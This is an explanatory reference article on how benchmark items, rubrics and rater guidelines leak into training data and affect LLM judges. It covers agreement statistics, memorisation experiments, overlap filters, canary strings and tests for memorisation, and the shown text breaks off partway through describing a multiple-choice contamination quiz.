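# Data contamination and memorised evaluation guidelines in language models used as judges

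## What is a model judge, and what could it have read beforehand?

A model judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare texts in place of a human rater. Researchers and companies use judges to grade chatbot answers, rate summaries, decide whether a web page fits a search query, and sort news reports or online comments into the categories of a social-science study. Human raters used to do this work from written instructions. Many of those instructions are now on the public web, along with many of the texts they rated and the labels they gave. Language models learn from the web, so a judge may already contain some version of the instructions, the texts or the correct labels. Contamination means that a model's training data includes material from an evaluation in which the model takes part.

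### One grading prompt, taken apart

The prompt below is an invention, but prompts in real use look much like it.

> Rate the fluency of this summary of a news article. Give 5 if every sentence is grammatical and easy to read, 3 if mistakes slow the reader down, and 1 if mistakes make the text hard to follow. Article: … Summary: … Summary by a professional editor, for comparison: … Reply with a single number.

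The first sentence of the prompt states the task, and the second is the rubric, which defines what earns each score. A rubric is one kind of guideline, meaning written instructions for raters. Another kind is a codebook, which lists labels and defines each one. The article and the summary together are the item. The editor's version is a reference answer, which many prompts omit. The last sentence specifies the form of the verdict. It could instead ask for a yes or no, or for the better of two summaries, and some judges also return an explanation or advice on improving the text, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*.

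Rubrics used in practice are longer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order and with nothing to indicate who wrote the candidate's solution. The rubric follows the steps of a German legal opinion and gives each step a percentage weight. The benchmark's developers also had people grade a subset of the solutions and compared their grades with the judge's. Testing a judge against human judgments in this way is called meta-evaluation.

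Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the whole arrangement into one line:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item, C is the rest of the prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the probability the model assigns to each possible continuation, and E is the verdict. The evaluator chooses x and writes C, but training has already fixed P_LLM, and the verdict depends on all three.

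That contribution is easiest to see when the prompt doesn't define what the judge should rate. SummEval is a public collection of news summaries with human ratings, and it includes the definition of fluency that its raters used. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that had judges rate fluency on SummEval. One prompt repeated the original definition but confused it with the unrelated notion of disfluent speech. Another used its own definition, and the third gave none, so the standard had to come from the model. A judge's prior is the standard it applies when the prompt supplies none, whatever stage of training that standard came from.

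Several stages of training could have shaped a model judge. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web. They then tune it on examples of instructions and good replies, and on human preferences between competing answers. Those preferences are often based on a written safety policy. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) write in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* that models "are not blank slates", because they have absorbed millions of documents that discuss or illustrate toxicity before anyone asks them to flag toxic comments. These documents disagree about what counts as toxic. One research dataset includes attacks on identity, another includes disruptive behaviour in online games, and a third includes speech against protected groups.

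Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. A guideline published after that date can't be in the data, though an earlier edition may be.

### Three kinds of contamination

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual classification of contamination, which has three types. Guideline contamination occurs when the training data include the instructions that annotators followed. For example, users need a licence for the ACE05 dataset, but anyone can find its detailed annotation guidelines online. Raw text contamination occurs when the training data include the texts without their labels. MultiCoNER 2, a test of whether models can pick out names in a sentence, takes its sentences from Wikipedia, and nearly every language model trains on Wikipedia. Annotation contamination occurs when the training data include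 the labels. CoNLL-2003, another name-recognition benchmark, is a likely case, since ChatGPT could generate portions of it. If the labels come from the test portion, Sainz and colleagues regard the experiment as void. If they come only from the training portion, comparisons with other models trained on that portion still hold, but nobody can claim any longer that the model did the task without examples.

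The three overlap in practice, because a good guideline contains worked examples, and a worked example is a text with its label. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of AI risks. They also extend guideline contamination to instructions to evaluators about how to evaluate a model, which brings it very close to the case of a judge.

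Sainz and colleagues, like most who work on contamination, wrote about the tested model, whose outputs are graded. When that model is contaminated, it scores higher than it should, and people prefer it to better ones. A contaminated judge grades every tested model in the comparison, so whatever it retains from training affects all the scores and may raise or lower them. Having seen the guideline gives a tested model only a modest advantage compared with having seen the answers. For a judge, the guideline matters more than the answers, because it describes the task the judge has to perform.

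Contamination can also make the judge itself look good. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn that if a judge was trained on a test collection and researchers then use the same collection to evaluate the judge, memorised labels will look like agreement with human judgment. Memorisation here means storing specific training text in a form that the model can reproduce or recognise. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) states in its limitations section that its judges may have seen the public test collection in training, and that this could inflate the results. Nobody outside the model developers could check this. As of 2025, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, no one had thoroughly investigated how much such contamination inflates judges' results on popular benchmarks.

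### Agreement, kappa and correlation

What "looking good" means here needs some arithmetic. Suppose human raters and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: pass | 84 | 6 |
| Humans: fail | 6 | 4 |

They give the same mark to 88 answers, so raw agreement is 0.88. But both sides pass 90 answers in 100, and two raters who handed out passes blindly at that rate would often coincide. They would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

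κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed everything would have a raw agreement of 0.90, higher than the judge in the table, but a kappa of 0.

Contamination can produce a mild version of the lazy judge. *DCR* (2025), a framework for quantifying contamination, gives the example of ArSen, a sentiment dataset in which 70% of the labels are neutral. A model that learned this proportion from a passing remark in its training text may lean towards neutral whenever the material looks familiar. If it answered neutral every time, it would match 70% of the labels but have a kappa of 0.

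Correlation, usually Pearson's r, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If humans give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the judge never matches the humans and kappa is about −0.23. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme example, a judge that marks 0.3 points too low throughout and has an r of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. The human annotators in that paper's data reached a kappa of 0.801 with one another. The harsh judge will rank systems correctly, but it will fail too many of them against a fixed pass mark. Rankings can also hide a lot of disagreement on individual labels. Dietz and colleagues cite work on conversational systems in which judge and humans ranked the systems identically, while their agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on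 the metric.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is large in real evaluations too. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, and cites one dataset where an agreement of 0.80 came with a kappa of 0.59. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the same answers from identical prompts. On one category they agreed most of the time because they labelled nearly every answer "false", and kappa was low. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and concluded that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. This somewhat overstates the gap, because both numbers could describe the same comparisons only if chance agreement were about 0.71,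 far more than fairly balanced labels produce. The 85% figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, which probably explains much of the difference.

None of these measures shows why verdicts match. A judge that had memorised the human labels and recited them would score a kappa of 1. Two models may agree because each reasoned to the answer, because both trained on the same leaked benchmark, or because their developers trained them in similar ways. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that agreement alone cannot distinguish these causes. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a biased judge can still be consistent. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues examined gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun, yet favoured an answer for its position. When the order of each pair was switched back and forth, the first answer's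 share of wins differed from 50% by 12.5 percentage points for one judge and 19.2 for the other.

### Shouldn't a rater know the guidelines?

An obvious objection is that a judge's existing knowledge of its guidelines should not count against it. Google, for example, has people compare search results from the current version of its search engine with results from a proposed one, and rate the pages under guidelines that it publishes. A rater who had never read those guidelines would be no use to the company.

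A judge's memory of a guideline is often harmless, and probably useful, because it matches the guideline in the prompt. Casanova and colleagues asked nine models to explain in their own words what each dataset was labelling, such as toxicity, and measured how close each explanation came to the dataset's official definition. Across 54 pairings of model and dataset, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a partial correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The correlation is moderate, but it is consistent with the knowledge being useful.

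A judge can go wrong when the guideline it memorised differs from the one it is given, which can happen when a guideline is revised. Google revises its rater guidelines from time to time. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines with a focus on spam* describes one revision that reworked the sections on the two worst grades of page quality, changed rating ranges and removed outdated examples. Human raters get the new edition and are told to forget the old one, but a model keeps whatever it retained from training, possibly from several editions. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label reports of possible protests, first under the 2021 definition of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects data on protests in the United States, and then under its 2024 definition.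 The share of reports that counted as protests fell by between 1.7 and 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A judge that kept using the old definition would be off by something like that amount, with no sign of the error in its output.

The evaluator may also want a rule that was never the public one. The Consortium's 2024 definition excludes labour strikes, while the codebook of CAMEO, another well-known scheme for coding political events, includes them. Both definitions are defensible, but a researcher who writes one into the prompt and gets labels based on the other has not measured what they intended.

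The third case is the hardest to notice because the judge seems to work. A team takes a public dataset, puts its public guideline in the prompt, finds that the judge agrees well with the human labels, and concludes that the judge follows the prompt. But the humans used the same guideline to produce those labels, so a judge that ignored the prompt and applied the guideline from memory would agree with them just as well. The team then changes the rule for its next project and relies on a validation that never tested whether the judge would follow the change. Mamaev and colleagues observe that researchers routinely report a model's labels as the product of the prompted definition and rarely test that assumption. Adherence is the degree to which judgments follow the guideline in the prompt when it and the prior disagree. Experiments so far differ widely in how much adherence they find. Mamaev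 and colleagues found that swapping definitions changed more labels than rewording them in every concept and model they tried. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criterion given to a small judge, and it reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

### Exposure, recall, dependence, distortion

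"The judge is contaminated" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Exposure means that the material was in the training data. Someone can prove it by finding the document in the training corpus, or the developer can disclose it. Few developers publish their corpora, so outsiders usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a guideline having been freely available online for years before the training cutoff. Such evidence makes exposure plausible but does not prove it.

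Recall means that the model can reproduce or recognise the material, as shown by its own output. Sainz and colleagues propose showing a model several consecutive examples from a dataset and checking whether it continues with the next one word for word. If it does, and the text is too specific to guess, this is also strong evidence of exposure. Failure is only weak evidence against exposure, because a model can train on a document without being able to recite it. Sainz and colleagues leave open whether a model gains anything from a benchmark it trained on but can't reproduce.

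Dependence means that the judgments would differ if the model had not learned the material. Only an intervention can show this. The most direct is to train the same model with and without the document, but hardly anyone outside a developer can do that, so researchers mostly change the guideline in the prompt and check whether the verdict on the same item changes. An unchanged verdict suggests dependence on a remembered guideline, but the judge may instead have misread the new rule, been too weak to apply it, or relied on a general idea of quality that does not come from any particular document. The evidence is stronger when the judge's errors match what the remembered guideline specifically prescribes.

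An evaluation is distorted when contamination makes scores too high, puts systems in the wrong order, or makes the judge seem more trustworthy than it is. Showing this requires a standard that the contamination could not have reached. Dietz and colleagues suggest collecting new human labels on new topics and checking whether the judge's agreement with them drops. A drop would suggest memorisation, though the new topics may just be harder.

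Each step can occur without leading to the next. In the toxicity study, Casanova and colleagues gave models the first 40% of a text from a dataset and compared the continuation with the real one, using three measures of similarity. On none of these measures did models that continued the texts more closely tend to label more accurately. A judge can also rely heavily on a guideline it remembers without distorting the results, as long as the evaluator wants that guideline applied.

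## How do test items, rubrics and guidelines get into training data, and when are they retained?

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly once a month. They filter these snapshots and add books, code and scientific papers. A public test set, rubric or rater manual can therefore enter a model's training data without anyone intending it.

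### The routes

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a dataset can end up in a snapshot of the web. Either its makers took the texts from the web, as with the film reviews in IMDB, or someone uploaded the finished dataset, for instance to the code-hosting site GitHub. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second. The Stack, a training corpus of code from GitHub, contains material from the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. According to the same report, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it stopped evaluating the model on that benchmark. OpenAI had also deliberately added parts of the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks.

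Research papers spread prompts as well as test items. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that 192 reported their prompts. Some published prompts are rubrics. The appendix of *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), for example, gives in full the prompts for scoring web documents on educational value, scientific content and toxicity. Research papers also reach training corpora. The Pile, a public collection of training text, includes papers from the preprint server arXiv, and *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an item from the science quiz OpenbookQA, together with its answer, in one of them. A rubric in an appendix could enter training data the same way, though none of these studies traced one.

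Organisations publish rater manuals so that people will read them. The ACE05 guidelines are free but the data are not, so a crawler can collect the guidelines without collecting any test items. Those guidelines and Google's manual for search raters were both online for years before the training cutoffs of current models, so both are likely to be in the training data.

Filtering may also remove a guideline after a crawler has collected it. The filters for C4, a widely used corpus, removed every line with fewer than three words or no final punctuation mark, and every page with a word from a list of obscenities. Rules like these would strip the headings and table cells from a rubric, and would delete an entire hate-speech codebook that quoted the slurs it covers.

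Test items and guidelines can also enter training data through what people write about them. Xu and colleagues traced leaked items to online quizzes based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to blogs and papers that quote items as examples. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) adds teaching materials, solution write-ups and translations. A crawl can pick up a lot of translated text. The largest single source in C4 is Google's patent site, and more than a tenth of the patents in the corpus come from offices that require a language other than English, so their English text is often a machine translation. Similarly, a model could learn what changed in Google's spam revision from the Search Engine Land article about it, without training on the manual.

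Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Sainz and colleagues warn that if the model that wrote the text was contaminated, the contamination may pass to the new one. Data that people supposedly wrote can also carry contamination, because some crowd workers use language models to do their tasks.

Finally, users supply training data. When a researcher pastes a test item into a chatbot, the company that runs it may keep the conversation and train on it. Balloccu and colleagues estimated how much evaluation material OpenAI could have collected this way in roughly the first year of ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy allowed training on conversations in the web interface but excluded data sent by programs through the API. In 90 of the 212 papers they examined, researchers had used the web interface, exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Over half of these datasets were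 exposed almost completely.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these conversations it trained on, so the numbers only measure how much data it could have used. If a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the whole dataset had been sent to the model, which may inflate the count. The count also leaves out unpublished experiments, which would raise it.

For judges, which datasets were exposed matters more than the total, because several are of the kind used in meta-evaluations of judges. Researchers had exposed over 95% of SummEval (the collection of rated summaries described earlier), of RealSumm and OpenMEVA (which also hold human ratings of generated text), and of the expert error annotations from a 2022 translation competition. A grading prompt in a chat window also puts the item together with the instructions for rating it and, in several of the papers, the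 correct label or reference answer. A crawler would more often find these on separate pages, if at all.

### What searches of open corpora have found

Some large training corpora are public, and researchers have searched them for test items. Dodge and colleagues searched C4, which contains 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single web snapshot of April 2019. They looked for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For tasks where a model writes text, C4 contained between 1.87% and 24.88% of the target texts, depending on the dataset. For QNLI, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question, C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. The Wikipedia text was widespread on the web, while most of the questions, which people had written for a dataset, were not. Dodge and colleagues reported no case in which hosting a dataset online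 had brought its inputs and labels into C4 together, although Sainz and colleagues later summarised the study as having found test sets crawled from GitHub.

Later searches were broader. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analysed ten corpora and found the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tasks. Sainz and colleagues (2024) collected 566 entries on 91 datasets from 23 contributors, and 432 of the entries reported some contamination. These figures don't give a contamination rate, because contributors chose what to report and used different methods, and any level above 0% counted as contamination.

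Xu and colleagues built an index that can count any string in 46 terabytes of text within seconds. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculated the share that occurs somewhere in the corpus:

η = (number of strings found at least once) / (number of strings in the item)

An item counts as clean if its η is below 20% and dirty if its η is 80% or more. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five of the 24 benchmarks. The Pile's text ends in 2020 and DCLM's in 2022, and the last two columns each cover a single crawl from early 2025.

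| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

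SQuAD's figure is the highest but also the least alarming, because for reading tasks Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. The jump from 2.7% to 33.0% between two crawls of the same year shows that contamination can depend heavily on which snapshot a developer uses. GPQA, which was released after the text in the Pile and DCLM ends, has begun to leak.

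Xu and colleagues also used a model judge to sort the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. In the first 2025 crawl, 58% did, and another 30.2% appeared without the answer.

Reddy M and Karmakar used a cruder method, searching the web for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged a question if the result snippets contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of them. This is close to the 13.5% in the table, probably by chance, because a page that a search engine finds today may not be in any model's training data.

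*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* checked three Portuguese corpora and found considerable contamination in only two test sets, both made from well-known Brazilian entrance exams. Leaving out the contaminated tasks hardly changed the models' results.

These searches covered only benchmark items and did not count copies of the ACE05 guidelines, Google's manual or any other guideline or rubric. The index that Xu and colleagues built has a public search page that accepts any string, so someone could search for a distinctive sentence from each edition of Google's manual and count its copies in each corpus. The search is exact and case-sensitive, so it would miss paraphrases and translations.

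### Why overlap filters leave the guideline in place

Developers know that test items leak, and many filter them out. The filters differ in detail but work roughly like this:

1. Take the text of every item in the benchmarks that the developer plans to report.
2. Cut each item into short overlapping pieces. OpenAI used 13-word pieces for GPT-3 and 50-character pieces for GPT-4.
3. Look up each piece in the training documents.
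4. Apply a threshold. The Portuguese study, following OpenAI's method for GPT-4, counts a document as contaminated if it contains three pieces of the same item. Google's rule for its PaLM model was that training data had to contain at least 70% of an item's eight-word pieces.
5. Delete the matching documents before training, or leave them in and report the scores on matching and non-matching items separately.

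Suppose a test item contains the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge for repairs until the spring." The sentence has 78 characters, so it contains five 50-character strings that begin at the start of a word. A web page that repeats the sentence exactly contains all five. A page that has "Wednesday" instead of "Tuesday" contains none, because all five include "Tuesday". The filter would miss the sentence after this one-word change, and it would also miss a translation.

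Filters can also remove more text than they need to. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of overlap rule to remove documents from a corpus, then trained a small model on the rest. In some runs they removed more than 30% of the tokens, and the model scored about as well as it did without filtering. Much of the flagged text had evidently not been helping the model on the tests.

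The filter misses the guideline because it searches only for the strings in step 1, which come from the test items. In the grading prompt at the start of this reference, the item is the article and its summary. Neither contains the words "Give 5 if every sentence is grammatical and easy to read", so a document can include the whole rubric without a match. If a guideline quotes a test item as a worked example, a filter that deletes whole documents would remove that guideline, but it would leave every copy that omits the example.

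A developer could run the same procedure on the guideline's own sentences, but few would see a reason to. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) classes guideline contamination as prior task understanding, alongside what a model learns from training on related datasets, rather than as contamination. That makes sense for a tested model, which is supposed to have learned what a task involves, but less sense for a judge that has to apply a different version of the rules. Deleting a guideline could also do harm, since a judge that has learned the official definition often labels more accurately.

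### Canary strings

Benchmark makers can also put a canary string, which is a long random code, in each file and ask developers to exclude any document containing it from their training data. Developers can easily search for the code, and false alarms are rare because it doesn't occur elsewhere by chance. Outsiders can also test whether a model completes the code, since a model that can do so must have trained on a document that contained it.

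This only works if developers run the search and the canary string stays with the text. Parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data even though the benchmark has a canary string. Someone who quotes an item in a blog post, translates it or pastes it into a chatbot usually leaves out the string. The string can also appear without the benchmark, for instance in a discussion of canary strings, so a model that completes it has not necessarily trained on the test items.

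ACE05 dates from 2005, long before benchmark makers adopted canary strings. Adding one to a guidelines manual now would not change the copies already in circulation.

### When exposure becomes memory

A model trained on a document may retain all of it, some phrases or nothing detectable. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how this depends on the model, the number of copies and the prompt. They call a passage extractable if the model, given the text that preceded it in training, reproduces it word for word when always picking the most likely next token. They tested models from the GPT-Neo family, which had trained on the Pile, on passages that occurred naturally in that dataset between two and about 900 times. The model had to produce the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, without a mistake.

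Memorisation rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length. A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but did so much more often when there were hundreds. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, continued 33% of passages correctly when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. To rule out lucky guesses, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on other web text. GPT-2 got about 6% right, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

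These percentages are high because the sample was deliberately weighted towards text with many copies. The 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. Because longer prompts draw out more memorised text, a short question can miss much of what a model retains.

*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models produce fewer perfect continuations as the required length grows. The number fell more between 32 and 48 tokens than between 64 and 96, which suggests that some passages are firmly memorised.

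Researchers can't separate the effect of the number of copies from that of other features of a text by observing existing models, since people copy some kinds of text more than others. They have to plant the material themselves. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on three versions of a 3.3-billion-token corpus, with three models per version. The first version had no additions, the second added the texts of the test items, and the third added the texts followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. On SQuAD, the score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 9.07 with no additions to 9.78 with the texts alone and 11.45 with the answers included. For news summaries, overlap with the reference summary rose in the same order, from 16.44 to 17.91 to 19.49. But on SST-2, a test of sentiment labelling, the texts alone helped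 more, giving 54.9% accuracy against 51.0% with the labels included and 48.3% with no additions. On MMLU, the model stayed below the 25% expected from guessing, so that result means little.

On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, the gains from repeated copies began to shrink at around ten copies, and at twenty some scores were below the clean model's. Jiang and colleagues note that the turning point may depend on model and corpus size, and that the pattern may not hold for every dataset.

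Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues tested much higher numbers of copies in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026). They added the test set of MATH, 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, to the training data between 0 and 3,162 times, and trained a separate model for each combination of copy count and model size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At about a hundred copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero, even for models trained on 316 copies, because the models had learned the solutions only as text.

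Yet even one copy left a trace. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, meaning how improbable a model finds the correct text. They estimated the lowest loss that clean training could ever reach, however large the model, and almost all the contaminated models beat it, including those that had trained on a single copy. A model can therefore retain something of a document long before it can recite it. (The estimate of the lowest possible loss is an extrapolation from small models.)

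Later training can weaken a model's memory of test items. After further training on fresh text, the contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test set for models trained on fewer than ten copies of it and raised the loss for those trained on more, apparently because the fine-tuning overwrote what they had memorised.

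Length matters here too. Let L_t be the loss at the t-th token of a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most models it follows

L_t ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

where E is a floor and the second term shrinks as the text goes on, because each token makes the next one easier to predict. If the model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance that it gets through a whole text of T tokens is e raised to minus the sum of all these losses. With a constant loss of only 0.01 per token, that chance is 61% for 50 tokens and 0.7% for 500. Only if E is close to zero and α is above 1 do the losses shrink fast enough for the model to recite a text of any length. That happened only at high doses.

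### What this means for a long guideline with many copies

A rater manual is much longer than a mathematics solution, and people have copied and quoted it in pieces. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports the closest experiment, which put passages from Project Gutenberg books into training data between 1 and 128 times and checked how closely models reproduced the next 500 tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 copies to reproduce a substantial part, and models with 3 and 8 billion needed fewer. Current judges are usually larger, so a few dozen copies might be enough for them to reproduce parts of a manual.

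How much a model retains may depend on the number of copies in its training data or on the share of the data they make up. In the experiment on MATH, a hundred copies of the test set came to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of what the largest model trained on. A thousand copies of a 100,000-token manual, ten times as many, would make up only 0.001% of a corpus of ten trillion tokens. If the share is decisive, the model should retain little of the manual, and the finding that fresh text weakens memorisation supports this. The results from the Pile suggest that the number of copies matters more. A 100-token passage with 800 copies makes up far less than a thousandth of a percent of that corpus, yet models reproduced passages with that many copies most often. A tiny share therefore does not prevent large models from memorising short passages.

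If repetition also makes guidelines more likely to be memorised, models should retain them unevenly, because widely quoted definitions and slogans have far more copies than exceptions deep in the document. Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation, but a filter that looks for identical documents won't catch the same definition quoted in many different articles. Older editions also tend to have more copies, because people have had years to copy and discuss them, while an edition published shortly before the training cutoff may have only a few. A judge could therefore retain the old wording better than the new, even though it trained on both.

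However, a model that can recite a guideline may not be able to grade by it, and the planting experiments tested neither ability with an actual guideline. Jiang and colleagues came closest when they planted the evaluation prompt, but they always planted it with the texts and answers, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. The models that memorised MATH could not apply the solutions to reworded problems, but they were far too small to do competition mathematics at all. A larger model might well learn something usable from the same exposure.

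Better performance after exposure to a document would not prove that a model remembered it. Palavalli and colleagues further trained some copies of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on summarisation test data and other copies on similar data that wasn't in the test. Both groups usually improved by about the same amount. An experiment on guidelines would need the same control, with one model trained on the guideline and another on different instructions for the same task. Both models would have to be able to grade by a written rule, which none of the models in the planting experiments was trained to do.

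## How can an outsider test whether a model has memorised a document?

Unlike the researchers who planted text in training data, someone who wants to use a commercial model as a judge usually doesn't know exactly what it was trained on. With many commercial models, an outsider can only send prompts and read replies. If a model's weights are public, anyone can also compute the probability it gives to each token of a chosen text, which allows further tests.

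### Continuing a text from its opening

The simplest test is to give the model the opening of a document and compare its continuation with the real one. The strict standard, extractability as Carlini and colleagues defined it, requires a word-for-word match with the text that followed the opening in the training data.

An outsider can't check whether a passage was in the training data, so they have to infer it from how well the model's output matches the passage. A match is stronger evidence when the text is hard to guess. Many testers also accept partial matches, often measured by the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a library's manual for grading book reviews contains the rule "A review under seventeen words counts as incomplete." Given "A review", a model that wasn't trained on the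 manual writes "under twenty words is incomplete". This output shares three of the six words in the real continuation ("under", "words" and "incomplete"), but misses "seventeen", the only word that couldn't be guessed. A tester therefore can't interpret an overlap of 0.5 without knowing what the same model scores on similar text that can't have been in its training data.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave the model a stronger cue. Their prompt names the dataset and the portion of it (training or test, for example), supplies the beginning of an item with its label, and tells the model to finish the item exactly as it appears there. A second prompt asks for a completion without naming the dataset. They took ten random items from each portion and tried two rules for deciding whether a model had trained on it:

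1. Score the completions for similarity to the real text, either with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence, or with BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning. Flag the portion if the prompt with the name scores significantly higher on average.
2. Have GPT-4 compare the completions from the prompt with the name to the originals. Flag the portion if it finds one exact match or two near-exact ones.

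GPT-4's average ROUGE-L score on the training portion of AG News, a set of labelled news reports, rose from 0.17 to 0.35 when the prompt named the dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such a rise, but a dataset's name also indicates what form the text should take. A model that has read about XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, will write one sentence when the prompt names it, and that alone can raise the score.

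Across 28 combinations of model and dataset portion, the second rule agreed with two human experts in 27, and the first rule in 20, with either measure. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the experts also judged by reading the model's completions. If a model had trained on a dataset but couldn't recite it, both the experts and GPT-4 would have missed it. Two checks used known training data. After fine-tuning on parts of three datasets, GPT-3.5 reproduced at least one item from each exactly. GPT-4, which OpenAI said had trained on material from the GSM8K training set, reproduced at least two problems from that set almost exactly.

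A tester can also remove text from the middle of a document and ask the model to restore it. Reddy M and Karmakar did this with six models, blanking out either the longest word of an MMLU question or one of its wrong answers. They flagged a question if the model restored the word exactly or recovered at least half of the missing answer. On average this flagged 72.5% of the questions, five times as many as their web search. For the missing words, their baseline was picking at random from the vocabulary, which would succeed about 0.002% of the time. This baseline is too low, because anyone can restore "capital" in "What is the … of France?" A fair baseline would come from questions written after the models' training cutoffs. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, restored no word exactly but partly recovered 76.6% of the missing answers. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a special form of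 memorisation, but a fault in how their program read the replies seems at least as likely, because the model also got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right.

### The multiple-choice quiz

A model may recognise a sentence that it can't reproduce. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests for this with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 rewrites each item four times, replacing words with synonyms and keeping the meaning. The tested model then picks the version with the dataset's exact wording, or a fifth option, "none".

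Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, whatever the options say, so the procedure has to correct for that:

1. Run the quiz with the four rewrites and no original, and count how often the model picks each position.
2. Keep the positions, other than "none", that it picked less than a fifth of the time.
3. Put the original in one of these positions in every question and run the quiz again. Repeat for each of the other positions kept.
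4. Take the best result as p_o and the rate at which the model picked that same position in step 1 as p_e, and compute Cohen's kappa from the two.

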